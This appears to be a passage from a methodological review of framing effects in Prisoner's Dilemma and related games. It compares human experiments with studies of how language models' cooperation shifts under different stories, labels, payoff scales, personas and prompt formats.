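The average effect would be a poor guide to the effect of any particular rewording. Goerg and colleagues more than doubled cooperation by reversing the direction of a transfer, but the same change had no detectable effect in the dictator game. Results differed by 17 points between two sets of dictator game instructions, while purely social labels had no effect. Moving from simultaneous to sequential play removed the effect of a name in one experiment, and in another the name had the opposite effect. The size of the effect also seems to differ between the groups experimenters recruit from.

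Small samples make these results harder to interpret. An experiment in which each person makes one choice needs about 175 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Three of the four Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in the table had far fewer. With 25 people per wording, an experiment would miss a true 15-point effect most of the time, and any statistically significant estimate would have to be nearly twice the true size.

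## Language models given the same payoffs in different stories

In the human experiments, a friendly name raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by about 15 percentage points on average. In Lorè and Heydari's experiment, a friendly story raised GPT-4's cooperation by almost 99 points. The model defected in all 300 runs when the two players were chief executives, and cooperated in about 296 of 300 when they were friends.

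The experiment dates from 2023, and newer models have long since replaced the three it tested. It is still worth examining closely because later researchers compare their work with it, and much of that work shares its main weakness.

### Chief executives and friends

Lorè and Heydari combined their five stories with four games, each of which arranges the same four payoffs (10, 5, 3 and 2) differently. The games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (also known as Chicken) and Prisoner's Delight. In Snowdrift, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 2 each, and if the choices differ, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 3. Each player's best reply is therefore the opposite of the other's choice. In Prisoner's Delight, two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get 2 each, and if the choices differ, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 3. Cooperation is therefore a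 dominant strategy, and there is no real dilemma.

Lorè and Heydari published their cooperation rates only as bar charts. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read the rates for two of the stories off those charts. Each cell below gives the rate for the business story first, then the friendship story.

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
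| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

The friendship story raised cooperation in every cell except the one where it was already 100%. But the two stories also set different goals, which are repeated at the end of each prompt. The goal is "the best possible outcome for your firm" in the business prompt and "the most harmonious outcome for your friendship" in the friendship prompt. Lorè and Heydari summarise the friendship story as a chat between friends who are trying to reach a compromise. The prompt never mentions compromise, but "harmonious" suggests a similar aim. A model that takes the friendship prompt's goal literally has a reason to choose C whatever the points are.

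The other three stories support this reading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated significantly more in two of the five stories, those about friends and environmental regulation. The goal in the environmental story is to serve the company's "interests and public image". In the remaining stories the player wants profit, a promotion or national advantage. So GPT-4 became more cooperative only in the two stories where the goal included something besides the player's own gain. Five stories are too few to prove that the goal made the difference, and the goal can't explain every result, since LLaMa-2 defected more in the business story than in the diplomatic and promotion stories in three of the four games, although all three stories set a selfish goal.

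Greater trust in a friend than in a rival executive can't explain the models' choices in Snowdrift. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q points on average, and defecting earns 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q. Cooperating is better only if q is below 1/6, so a player who wants points should cooperate less with someone they trust more. But when the other player was a friend instead of a rival executive, cooperation rose from 0% to 99% for GPT-4 and from 14% to 93% for LLaMa-2. Either the models were pursuing something other than points or they weren't working from the payoffs at all.

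Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain a few of its choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between friends, it answered that the friendship mattered "beyond this interaction", even if that meant getting fewer points. It also said that meeting only once was a reason to cooperate, because the friends would have no later chance to put things right. GPT-4 seems to have adopted the friendship as its goal, but these explanations are weak evidence about the 300 counted runs, in which the prompt required a single letter with no explanation. Lorè and Heydari also capped replies at 50 tokens (word fragments) for the OpenAI models and 8 for LLaMa-2, which left little room to work through four payoffs in writing, whereas many current models reason at length before they answer.

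### A score for robustness

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a single number for how steady a model's choices are across stories. It relies on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P be the distribution of a model's choices under one story, Q the distribution under another, and M the average of the two. The divergence is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σₐ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)],

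where each sum runs over the available actions a. The robustness score is then

R = 1 − D(P, Q).

(Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use natural logarithms and divide by log 2, which gives the same result.) If somebody tosses a coin to pick one of the two stories, runs the model once and shows you only its choice, D is the average amount of information, in bits, that the choice gives you about which story it was. R is 1 if the model plays both stories alike, since you learn nothing from its choice, and 0 if it always defects in one and always cooperates in the other, since its choice then identifies the story.

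GPT-4's cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 0 for the business story and 0.987 for the friendship story, so M puts 0.4935 on cooperation and 0.5065 on defection. The sum for the business story has only one term, because the model always defected:

log₂(1/0.5065) = 0.981.

The sum for the friendship story is

0.987 × log₂(0.987/0.4935) + 0.013 × log₂(0.013/0.5065) = 0.987 − 0.069 = 0.918.

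Averaging the two sums gives D = 0.950, so R = 1 − D = 0.05. GPT-3.5 cooperated at rates of 0.087 and 0.323. Its two sums are 0.075 and 0.055, which average to D = 0.065, so R is about 0.94.

That score looks excellent even though the model's cooperation rate nearly quadrupled. Moderate shifts lower the score only slightly because the divergence grows slowly at first. For example, if a friendly name raises people's cooperation from 50% to 65%, about the average human effect, they score 0.98.

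A high score does not show skill either. GPT-3.5 scores 0.95 in Prisoner's Delight, even though it defected 81% of the time in the business story and 57% of the time among friends, and defecting always earns less in that game. GPT-4 scores a perfect 1 by choosing the right action every time, but choosing by coin flip would also score 1.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no models themselves. They converted the heights of the bars in Lorè and Heydari's charts into counts out of 300, then shrank every effect by 30% to be conservative. The shrinking raises GPT-4's robustness score in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0.05 to 0.34. Over all three models and four games, they report a robustness of 0.783 and a rise in cooperation of 30.7 points from the business story to the friendship story. Without the shrinking, the figures are about 0.69 and 44 points. The 30% is arbitrary, and they state that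 it isn't an estimate of how badly they might have misread the charts. They present it as a stress test of their conclusion, but multiplying an effect by 0.7 can't remove or reverse it, so the conclusion was certain to pass.

### Stories, numbers and bare payoffs

Comparing two stories can't show how a model would play without one. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more recent models on games with stories, and tested 14 of them without stories as well. They started from a public catalogue of about 1,600 risks from AI and had GPT-5.1 turn the suitable ones into two-player games, each with a story, two named actions and payoffs between −10 and 10. GPT-5.1 also graded the games, and 1,535 passed, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. In all but five of the 1,535, the payoffs are in the order the intended game requires.

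In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. The story ranks the outcomes in words. Accelerating while the rival holds back is the minister's "best outcome", and holding back while the rival accelerates is "by far my worst case". Claude 4.5 Opus accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

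Each model played both sides of every scenario. Cobben and colleagues counted how often the pair of choices gave the largest total payoff, and how often it was a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these outcomes are joint cooperation and joint defection, respectively. They did this for the story alone, for the story with its payoffs printed as numbers, and for a bare payoff table with the actions renamed "Action A" and "Action B".

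Models differed widely on the stories alone. The table gives the share of Prisoner's Dilemmas in which both sides cooperated, for seven of the models.

| Model | Story alone | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% |

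Given payoff tables without a story, the models reached the equilibrium in an average of 91.2% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Chance cannot plausibly explain changes of this size. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on a sample of the stories, 92% of results matched the most common result for the same scenario.

Printing the numbers next to the story had a much smaller effect. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 points on average and welfare-maximising play fell by 10.6. Welfare-maximising play fell by 15 to 30 points in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 models. It hardly changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose in Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude 4.5 Sonnet stopped cooperating only when the story was removed.

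The stories contain relevant facts that the payoffs leave out. The minister's story mentions accidental escalation and the moral harm of an arms race, while the payoff table shows only what each of the two players gets. The story therefore gives someone who cares about the people the weapons might kill a reason to cooperate that is missing from the table. A model that behaves differently when given only the table isn't necessarily inconsistent.

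Adding numbers to an unchanged story is closer to a pure rewording. A self-interested player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not need the numbers, because the words already rank the four outcomes and that ranking makes defection dominant. In Chicken, the size of the payoffs can matter because it determines how likely the other player must be to back down before holding firm is the better choice. The averages combine both games, so part of the shift could be a reasonable response to the added information. The numbers may also lead the model to assume that it should maximise points.

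In Chicken, removing the story raised welfare-maximising play by 2 points on average, which is another reason not to conclude that bare payoffs simply make models selfish. Joint defection is the worst outcome in Chicken, so even a self-interested player has reason to be cautious. Models that stopped cooperating in one game but continued in the other were probably responding to the payoffs.

This doesn't hold for every model. On the bare tables, Llama 3.2 3B reached the equilibrium in practically every Prisoner's Dilemma. But in the games that Cobben and colleagues call No Conflict, where the same outcome is best for both players, its success rate dropped from 100% to zero. A model could produce both results without playing strategically, by giving the same answer to every table.

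### Allies and enemies

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) varied the relationship between the players, such as whether they were rivals or allies, along with the topic and whether the world was real or imaginary. They had a Llama model write 100 Prisoner's Dilemma stories for each of 60 combinations, then gave the 6,000 stories to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model every story twice, with the letters for the two actions swapped the second time.

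GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral acquaintances in 61% and with enemies in 44%. Llama 3.3 cooperated with allies in 54% of cases and with enemies in 40%. The topic made a larger difference for Llama, which cooperated in 75% of stories about twenty-first-century world politics and 26% of those about sport. Some combinations of story details produced much larger differences. When the players were allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of real-world stories and 37% of imaginary ones.

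The models often remarked that a story was a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their choices varied just as much when they did. Robinson and Burden could predict 70 to 74% of the choices from the topic, the world, the relationship and the order of the options, so a large part of the variation is systematic rather than random.

The stories may not all describe the same game. Robinson and Burden fixed the intended payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0, but told the story writer not to print them, so that the models wouldn't fall back on a memorised textbook answer. Some stories keep the payoff structure anyway, and one about Apple and Google even gives each company a "happiness level" of 3, 0, 5 or 1. But in another story, the leaders of New Zealand and Sweden decide whether to endorse a candidate in the American election. A leader who endorses alone suffers a backlash, but the story never mentions any gain for the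 one who stayed neutral. Without that gain, defection may not be dominant, and it becomes reasonable to cooperate with an ally you expect to cooperate too.

Which action counts as cooperation also changes with the story. In a Cold War story about the United States and Britain, cooperating means increasing the military presence in Europe, and defecting means spending on economic aid. A model that tends to avoid military build-ups would look uncooperative. The experiment is good evidence that a model's behaviour in one strategic story poorly predicts its behaviour in another. But it isolates the effect of framing much less well than Lorè and Heydari's experiment, where every prompt includes the payoffs.

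### Contracts, privacy and hunger

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a repeated public goods game, each in a neutral version and three versions with moral content. In the first moral version, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, rival AI companies can violate their users' privacy to win customers. In the third, rival manufacturers can save money with a process that harms the environment. The other player either always cooperated or always defected, but the models weren't told this.

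All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions, and the average cooperation rate rose from 17% to 41%. GPT-4o went from 20% to 68%, DeepSeek-R1 from 1% to 15%, and Qwen3-235B from 0% to 8%. Cooperating led to much lower payoffs. On a scale where 100 means the best available payoff in every round, GPT-4o's result fell from 80 to 32.

The moral versions add either a promise or harm to people outside the game, and both are good reasons to act differently. Backmann and colleagues also gave the models no explicit goal, so a model that gave up some profit to keep its contract wasn't disobeying instructions. Most models cooperated more in the contract story than in the other two, even though misreporting hurts only the partner, while the other stories have victims outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest this is because the contract story has partners and the others have competitors.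 The contract itself could equally be the reason, since the experiment doesn't test the two separately.

This experiment has a useful control that most of the others lack. Backmann and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of two of their prompts, changing the sentences but not the story, and ran them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation changed by 1.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, whereas the moral stories had changed it by 48 and 15 points in the same two models. Two prompts are a small sample, but the content of the story affected these models far more than its wording did.

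Backmann and colleagues also ran versions in which a player whose payoff fell below a threshold was out of the game, and all the models cooperated less under that threat. In *Words Matter* (Kořínek and Štekerová, 2026), by contrast, hunger-themed wording increased cooperation. Four open models (Mistral, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3) played 25-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other under neutral, positive and hunger-themed wording. Positive wording raised cooperation by 4 to 9 points, and hunger-themed wording raised it by as much as 80. The wording made a statistically significant difference in 13 of the 16 pairings.

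The two results are compatible. Backmann and colleagues added a rule, a threshold that makes it dangerous to be exploited even once, while Kořínek and Štekerová kept the payoffs constant and changed only the language. Perhaps the hunger story made joint defection look like shared starvation, which gave the players a common aim that isn't reflected in the points. Repetition could also enlarge the effect. Players respond to each other's earlier moves, so wording that changes the first few rounds can affect all 25.

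Llama 3.2's choices barely changed with the wording. That isn't good evidence of robustness, given how Llama 3.2 3B answered Cobben and colleagues' bare payoff tables.

### Wordings that add less

Stories about gains and losses can have the same payoffs but describe different situations. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested five model set-ups, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on decisions with no second player. In one, a coach with two minutes left in a championship match chooses between a certain advantage of half a point, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two, each worth half a point on average. In the gain version, the match is tied, and 89% of answers took the certain half point. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the same numbers describe points that the coach stops the opponents from adding to their lead. In this version,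 86% of answers chose the riskiest plan.

Payne reads this as the human tendency to take more risk when facing a loss. But in the tied match a half-point lead is enough to win, while no plan in the other version makes up the 15-point deficit, so a coach who wants to win rather than maximise the average score has good reason to treat the two differently. In a story about a career change, the effect reversed, and the models chose the safe option in 87% of answers under the threat of loss and 42% under the prospect of gain. A story about a business merger produced almost no difference. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices as pure mathematics, the framing effect disappeared.

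The give and take versions that Goerg and colleagues used with people avoid the coach's problem because the player has the same starting position and payoffs in both.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the prompt for a Prisoner's Dilemma includes a score for how similar the two players are. The researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the score to match, so that 80% similar became 20% different. Models cooperated less when the prompt described differences.

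The payoffs, the goal and the degree of similarity between the players are the same in both versions. Even a player who cooperates because it expects a similar player to make the same choice should respond to the degree of similarity, not to how it is described. The only remaining reason to choose differently is that a writer who mentions differences may be hinting that they matter. This comparison is therefore much better evidence of sensitivity to wording than one between friends and executives, even though the change is far less dramatic.

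### Newer models without a story

Models also cooperate at different rates when the wording is neutral. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play repeated games in which the actions were labelled with arbitrary letters. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Between generations, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. A framing effect measured on one generation may not appear in the next, if only because a model that already defects almost always can't defect much more in a hostile story.

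A neutrally worded prompt can still present a situation that isn't neutral. Claude 4.5 Opus never reached joint cooperation in Cobben and colleagues' bare, one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. In Affonso's ten-round social dilemmas, it cooperated 56% of the time in the last round, when defection could no longer provoke retaliation. Affonso's prompts had no story, but they included a record of how the other player had behaved.

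Affonso planned to add cover stories but did not run them at scale. His neutral baseline includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cobben and colleagues did compare stories with bare payoffs, but their newest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, date from late 2025.

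## Language models given small changes of label, number, order or sentence

A new story can introduce friendship, a contract or victims outside the game, any of which gives a player some reason to choose differently. Swapping two labels or multiplying every penalty by ten gives no such reason, so a change in behaviour is much harder to justify. Some of these changes in behaviour are nearly as large as those produced by new stories.

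### Swapping "cooperate" and "defect"

In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) gave GPT-4o and the open model Mistral-Nemo a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs in years of prison. In the standard version, two prisoners who cooperate serve 1 year each and two who defect serve 3 years each. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 5 years. The flipped version swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the rules, so two prisoners who "defect" serve 1 year each, and one who "cooperates" while the other "defects" goes free. Both versions include the statement that fewer years are better.

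This is strictly a relabelling. Suppose a player who works from the payoffs picks "defect" in a share d of standard games. In the flipped version the same action is called "cooperate", so the player's rate of choosing "defect" should become 1 − d. A player who responds only to the words stays at d. This test works without deciding which action is correct, which is useful because the game repeats without a stated end and opening with a friendly move is a reasonable strategy.

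Ong wrote three versions of the prompt. One calls the game an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Another drops the name but keeps the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third describes a competition in which players lose dollars, and replaces "cooperate" with X and "defect" with Y. Each model played each version with and without an instruction to reason first, 20 times in each condition. The table shows how often the first move was "defect" (or Y), in the standard version and then the flipped one.

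| Model | Game named | Name removed | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 0% → 35% | 5% → 100% |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 70% | 25% → 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% | 11% → 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, answer only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, the two models never chose "defect" in 160 runs. They therefore opened with the action that helps both players in the standard version, but with the action that exploits the other player in the flipped version, where the labels were swapped. Someone who saw only the flipped results might have concluded that the models had correctly found the dominant action of a single round.

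In the excerpts Ong prints, both models recommend tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In the flipped game, tit-for-tat has to open with the move called "defect", because that is the friendly one. Missing this is somewhat understandable, since a student who knew the Prisoner's Dilemma and saw these rules in an exam might well assume that someone had mixed up the two words.

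With X and Y, both models came close to what a player following the payoffs would do. GPT-4o with reasoning went from 5% to 100%, compared with an expected 95%. Without reasoning, it went from 25% to 70%, compared with an expected 75%. Mistral-Nemo fell short by 14 and 10 points, gaps that chance can produce in 20 runs. But this version also removed the prison and turned years into dollars, so the labels may not explain the whole change. A version in which prisoners choose between X and Y would have isolated the effect of the labels.

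Without the game's name, GPT-4o adapted to the flipped rules in 70% of runs (14 of 20) when it answered at once, but in only 35% (7 of 20) when it reasoned first. Ong suggests that reasoning may make a model rely more on its assumptions about a game. The evidence for this is thin. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, and with X and Y, reasoning was associated with a stronger response to the swap.

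In one excerpt, GPT-4o correctly copied the outcomes for joint cooperation (3 years each) and joint defection (1 year each), but it took the one-sided outcomes from the textbook version, in which a lone defector goes free and a lone cooperator serves 5 years. Ong blames this mistake for the model's choice of "cooperate". But even under the mistaken rules, "defect" is better for each player whatever the other does, and it is also better for the pair. If the excerpt is typical, GPT-4o chose "cooperate" because of the word, even though the payoffs it described favored "defect".

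Both models date from 2024, and Ong tested none of the newer ones trained to reason at length. A current model may well handle the swap.

### The same penalties in other units

Han and colleagues ran a much larger test. The penalties in their Prisoner's Dilemma were 0, 2, 6 and 10, and they multiplied these by ten different numbers, from 0.01 (giving 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1) to 1,000 (giving 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000). They used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

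Five models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves, and the prompt announced the number of rounds. Each player also received a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Forty games for every combination of model, multiplier and language made 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The models wrote only about two tokens per decision, so they could not have worked through the payoffs in writing.

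The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate over the ten multipliers, averaged over languages and personas.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% (× 0.01) | 91.0% (× 2) | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% (× 0.01) | 68.0% (× 5) | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% (× 1,000) | 87.2% (× 0.25) | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% (× 100) | 49.4% (× 0.1) | 9.5 |
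| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% (× 0.25) | 45.2% (× 1) | 8.1 |

The highest of ten rates always exceeds the lowest, even for a player who ignores the multiplier, so Han and colleagues shuffled the multipliers among the games 2,000 times and recomputed the range each time. No shuffle produced a range as large as the real one for four of the models, and only a handful did for Claude.

Most of the change happens at small multipliers, but it isn't steady. Grok's cooperation rises from 27% at 0.01 to 82% at 0.25, drops to 63% at 0.5, and returns to 81% at 1. It drops again from 88% at 10 to 65% at 100, then recovers to 87% at 1,000. Both dips appear in all five languages, so they are unlikely to be noise, and simply responding more strongly to larger penalties would not produce them. At 0.5 the prompt lists penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The best-known textbook version uses the same four numbers as points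 to win, which makes 5 the best result instead of the worst. Grok may have confused the two versions, but that can't explain the dip at 100, where the numbers are 0, 200, 600 and 1,000.

The multiplier affected even the first move, when a player had seen only the instructions. Grok's first-move cooperation varied by 76 points across the multipliers, Gemini's by 37 and Qwen's by only 5. So for most of the models, the effect does not depend on how the players have treated each other.

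**Personas.** The next table gives the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. At the two smallest multipliers, no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1.

| Model | × 0.01 and × 0.1 | × 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
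| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

When the penalties were small, all five models cooperated more if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every multiplier, while Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona once the penalties were larger. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated in 7% of moves when told it was cooperative and in 80% when told it was selfish.

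The persona line is ambiguous because the game's story is a criminal interrogation, in which a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. Han and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation for the Qwen and Grok results. It does not explain why Claude and Gemini would take the word one way when the largest penalty is 1 and the other way when it is 2.5. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the persona in the expected direction at every multiplier. Han and colleagues report it separately because its provider had marked it as a preview, so others may be unable to test the same version.

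Averaging over the five models makes the effect of the multiplier look smaller than it is, because the models often move in opposite directions. For example, when the multiplier rises from 0.01 to 0.1, Grok's cooperation rises by 17 points while Gemini's falls by 10. Across the ten multipliers, the five-model average varies by 15 points, but the individual models vary by an average of 25. In one analysis, leaving out Grok makes the effect shared by all the models statistically undetectable, although each of the other four still responds to the multiplier.

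Averaging over personas hides even more of the change in Claude's cooperation, which averaged 37.9% at 0.1 and 37.1% at 0.25. Half the players had each persona, so each persona's rate can be calculated from the average and the difference between the two rates. Cooperation rose from about 26% to 47% under the cooperative persona and fell from about 50% to 27% under the selfish one. Claude has the smallest range in the first table mostly because these changes cancel out.

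**Number format and translation.** Multiplying penalties by 0.01 also changes how they look. Decimals below 1 are less common in descriptions of rewards, and the software that feeds text to a model splits them differently from whole numbers. Han and colleagues tested one part of this on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by printing three decimal places instead of two, which changed cooperation by about 1 point. Raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1, with three decimal places both times, changed it by almost 10. Trailing zeros are therefore not the cause, at least in this model. Nobody tried the harder test of writing penalties as fractions or in words.

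The effect also differs between languages. Grok's cooperation ranges from 14% to 100% in English but only from 39% to 77% in Chinese. The Chinese and Arabic prompts have the mismatched goal sentence, which asks for a maximum reward in a game of penalties, so comparing either with English doesn't isolate the effect of language. But that sentence is the same at every multiplier, so it can't by itself cause the changes within Chinese or Arabic. The French and English prompts don't have this mismatch, and their results still differ. When the multiplier rises from 0.01 to 0.5, Claude's cooperation falls from 65% to 33% in French but rises from 35% to 42% in English.

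People also respond to the size of payoffs, but in a different way. In the experiments that Han and colleagues review, raising real stakes has modest effects, usually in the same direction within a game, and mostly when the money is large compared with people's income. If models had merely picked up this habit from human writing, they should react most to the largest stakes, but much of the change here happened at penalties of 10 or less.

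*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, tested three older models with three multipliers and two languages. Its results are difficult to use because its description of the game is inconsistent. It ranks the payoffs as 10 > 6 > 2 > 0, as if more were better, but treats Option A as defection, which is correct only if the numbers are penalties. If they are gains, Option B is defection, and every reported cooperation rate is a defection rate.

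### One vote in two wordings

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) changed whole sentences. It asked 82 models from 11 families to take part in an imaginary vote with lives at stake. Here are the two prompts, clause by clause.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Now every living human must choose between option A and option B." | None |
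| People who choose A | "If you choose option A, you will survive." | No separate statement |
| People who choose B | You die if "less than 50% of people choose Option B" | They die if "more than 50% of people choose Option A" |
| Everyone | No statement | All survive if "more than 50% of people choose Option B" |
| Ending | The votes will be public. Which option would you choose if you were a living person? Answer with one letter. | The same |

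Wang and Zhang gave each model each wording 20 times, which produced 1,640 replies per wording. The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the first wording and 68.8% of replies to the second.

Are these really the same game? Let b be the share of people who choose B. Wang and Zhang compare the two wordings in a table with two cases, b below 50% and b at 50% or above, and find the same survivors in both. But the table fills in several things that the prompts leave out:

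- **An exact tie.** If b is exactly 50%, the first wording spares the people who chose B, because 50% is not less than 50%. Neither condition in the second wording applies, so their fate is unstated.
- **The fate of people who choose A.** If A wins, the second wording condemns those who chose B and leaves the reader to infer that the others live.
- **People who don't vote.** The first wording requires everyone to choose. The second does not. If 45% choose A, 40% choose B and 15% abstain, people who chose B die under the first wording, and the second has no rule for the case.

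With billions of voters an exact tie hardly matters, and few readers would imagine that people who choose A might die too. On the natural reading, the same people survive under both wordings, and A is a dominant strategy for anyone who cares only about surviving. This is easier to see in the first wording, which states that anyone who picks A survives. The second mentions survival only when it says that everyone lives if a majority picks B, though a careful reader could infer that anyone who picks A survives regardless.

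Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but everyone also survives if everyone chooses A. If you value all lives equally, the right vote depends on what others will do. If there are N voters and you consider every value of b equally likely, your vote for B has about a 1/N chance of taking B from just under half to half, which would save about N/2 people. On average, then, your vote saves half a life. But you die if B falls short, which has a probability of one half. The expected gain and loss are equal, so slightly more optimism about B makes it the better vote.

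The vote is therefore closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma. An altruistic player could reasonably expect people who read the second wording to lean towards B, and so vote B. A model that tried only to survive would not have that reason to vote B. The prompts don't set a goal, so the result can't show which kind of player the models were imitating.

Refusals and other replies that chose neither option made up 6% of replies to the first wording (98) and 10% of replies to the second (166). Among the replies that did choose, B's share rises from 4.5% to 76.5%, so refusals didn't create the effect. In some model families, they make it look smaller. The Claude models refused about a quarter of the time under each wording, but all 210 of their remaining answers to the first wording were A, and all 200 of their remaining answers to the second were B.

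The size of the change varied considerably among the other families. The share of B choices rose from 0% to 100% for the Mistral models, from 0% to 85% for the Llama models, and from 0% to 38% for the Gemini models. DeepSeek's rise from 25% to 35% was not statistically significant. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, so the 1,640 replies per wording provide much less evidence than independent replies would. This hardly matters for a difference of 64 points, but it does for a family such as DeepSeek, which had three models in the sample. If one of them switched completely from one option to the other, the family's rate would move by 33 points.

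Wang and Zhang also compared replies with and without visible reasoning. The share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25% with reasoning and from 5% to 81% without it. Reasoning may have helped models notice that A is safe under both wordings. But the two groups may contain different models, which could explain the difference instead. Running the same models with reasoning switched on and off would distinguish between these explanations.

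### The order of the options

The order in which a prompt lists a game's options does not affect the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues tested whether it affects models' choices, using 180 stories in which two players must choose the same option without communicating. Random choices would match half the time. With the default order, the models succeeded in 85% of cases. Shuffling the order lowered this rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

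A model that always takes the first option matches a copy of itself every time if both see the same list. If each copy gets its own random order, it matches half the time. Under that assumption, a loss of 10.5 points is consistent with position deciding about a fifth of the cases and the content of the options deciding the rest.

Taking the first option can be a sensible way for two people to match each other's choice if they know they are looking at the same list. But the models had no assurance that the other player's list was in the same order. The result also means that the 85% partly reflects the layout of the prompt and overstates how well the models would coordinate if two companies had written their prompts separately.

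### Prose, bullet points and tables

The largest effect of a minor change comes from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, in which pairs of identical models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers gave the models a persona written as two sentences of prose, a list of four bullet points or a small table, all meant to have the same content. The persona told the player to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour, adjust its strategy to gain an advantage and stay competitive. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the prose persona and in 23% with the bullet points.

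Separately, they kept the persona in prose and compared the standard, moral and risk descriptions of the game, with 30 runs per condition. The table shows the change in cooperation in percentage points.

| Model | Persona: prose to bullets | Persona: prose to table | Game: standard to moral | Game: standard to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 | +19 | +5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 | +1 | +3 |
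| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 | −9 | −8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 | +2 | −7 |

The largest difference between any two descriptions of the game ranged from 3 points for Claude to 19 for GPT-5.2, and Gemini's 9-point difference was not statistically significant. The largest difference between persona formats ranged from 8 points for DeepSeek to 78 for Claude. A researcher who tested the wording of the rules but not the format of the persona could have missed by far the larger effect.

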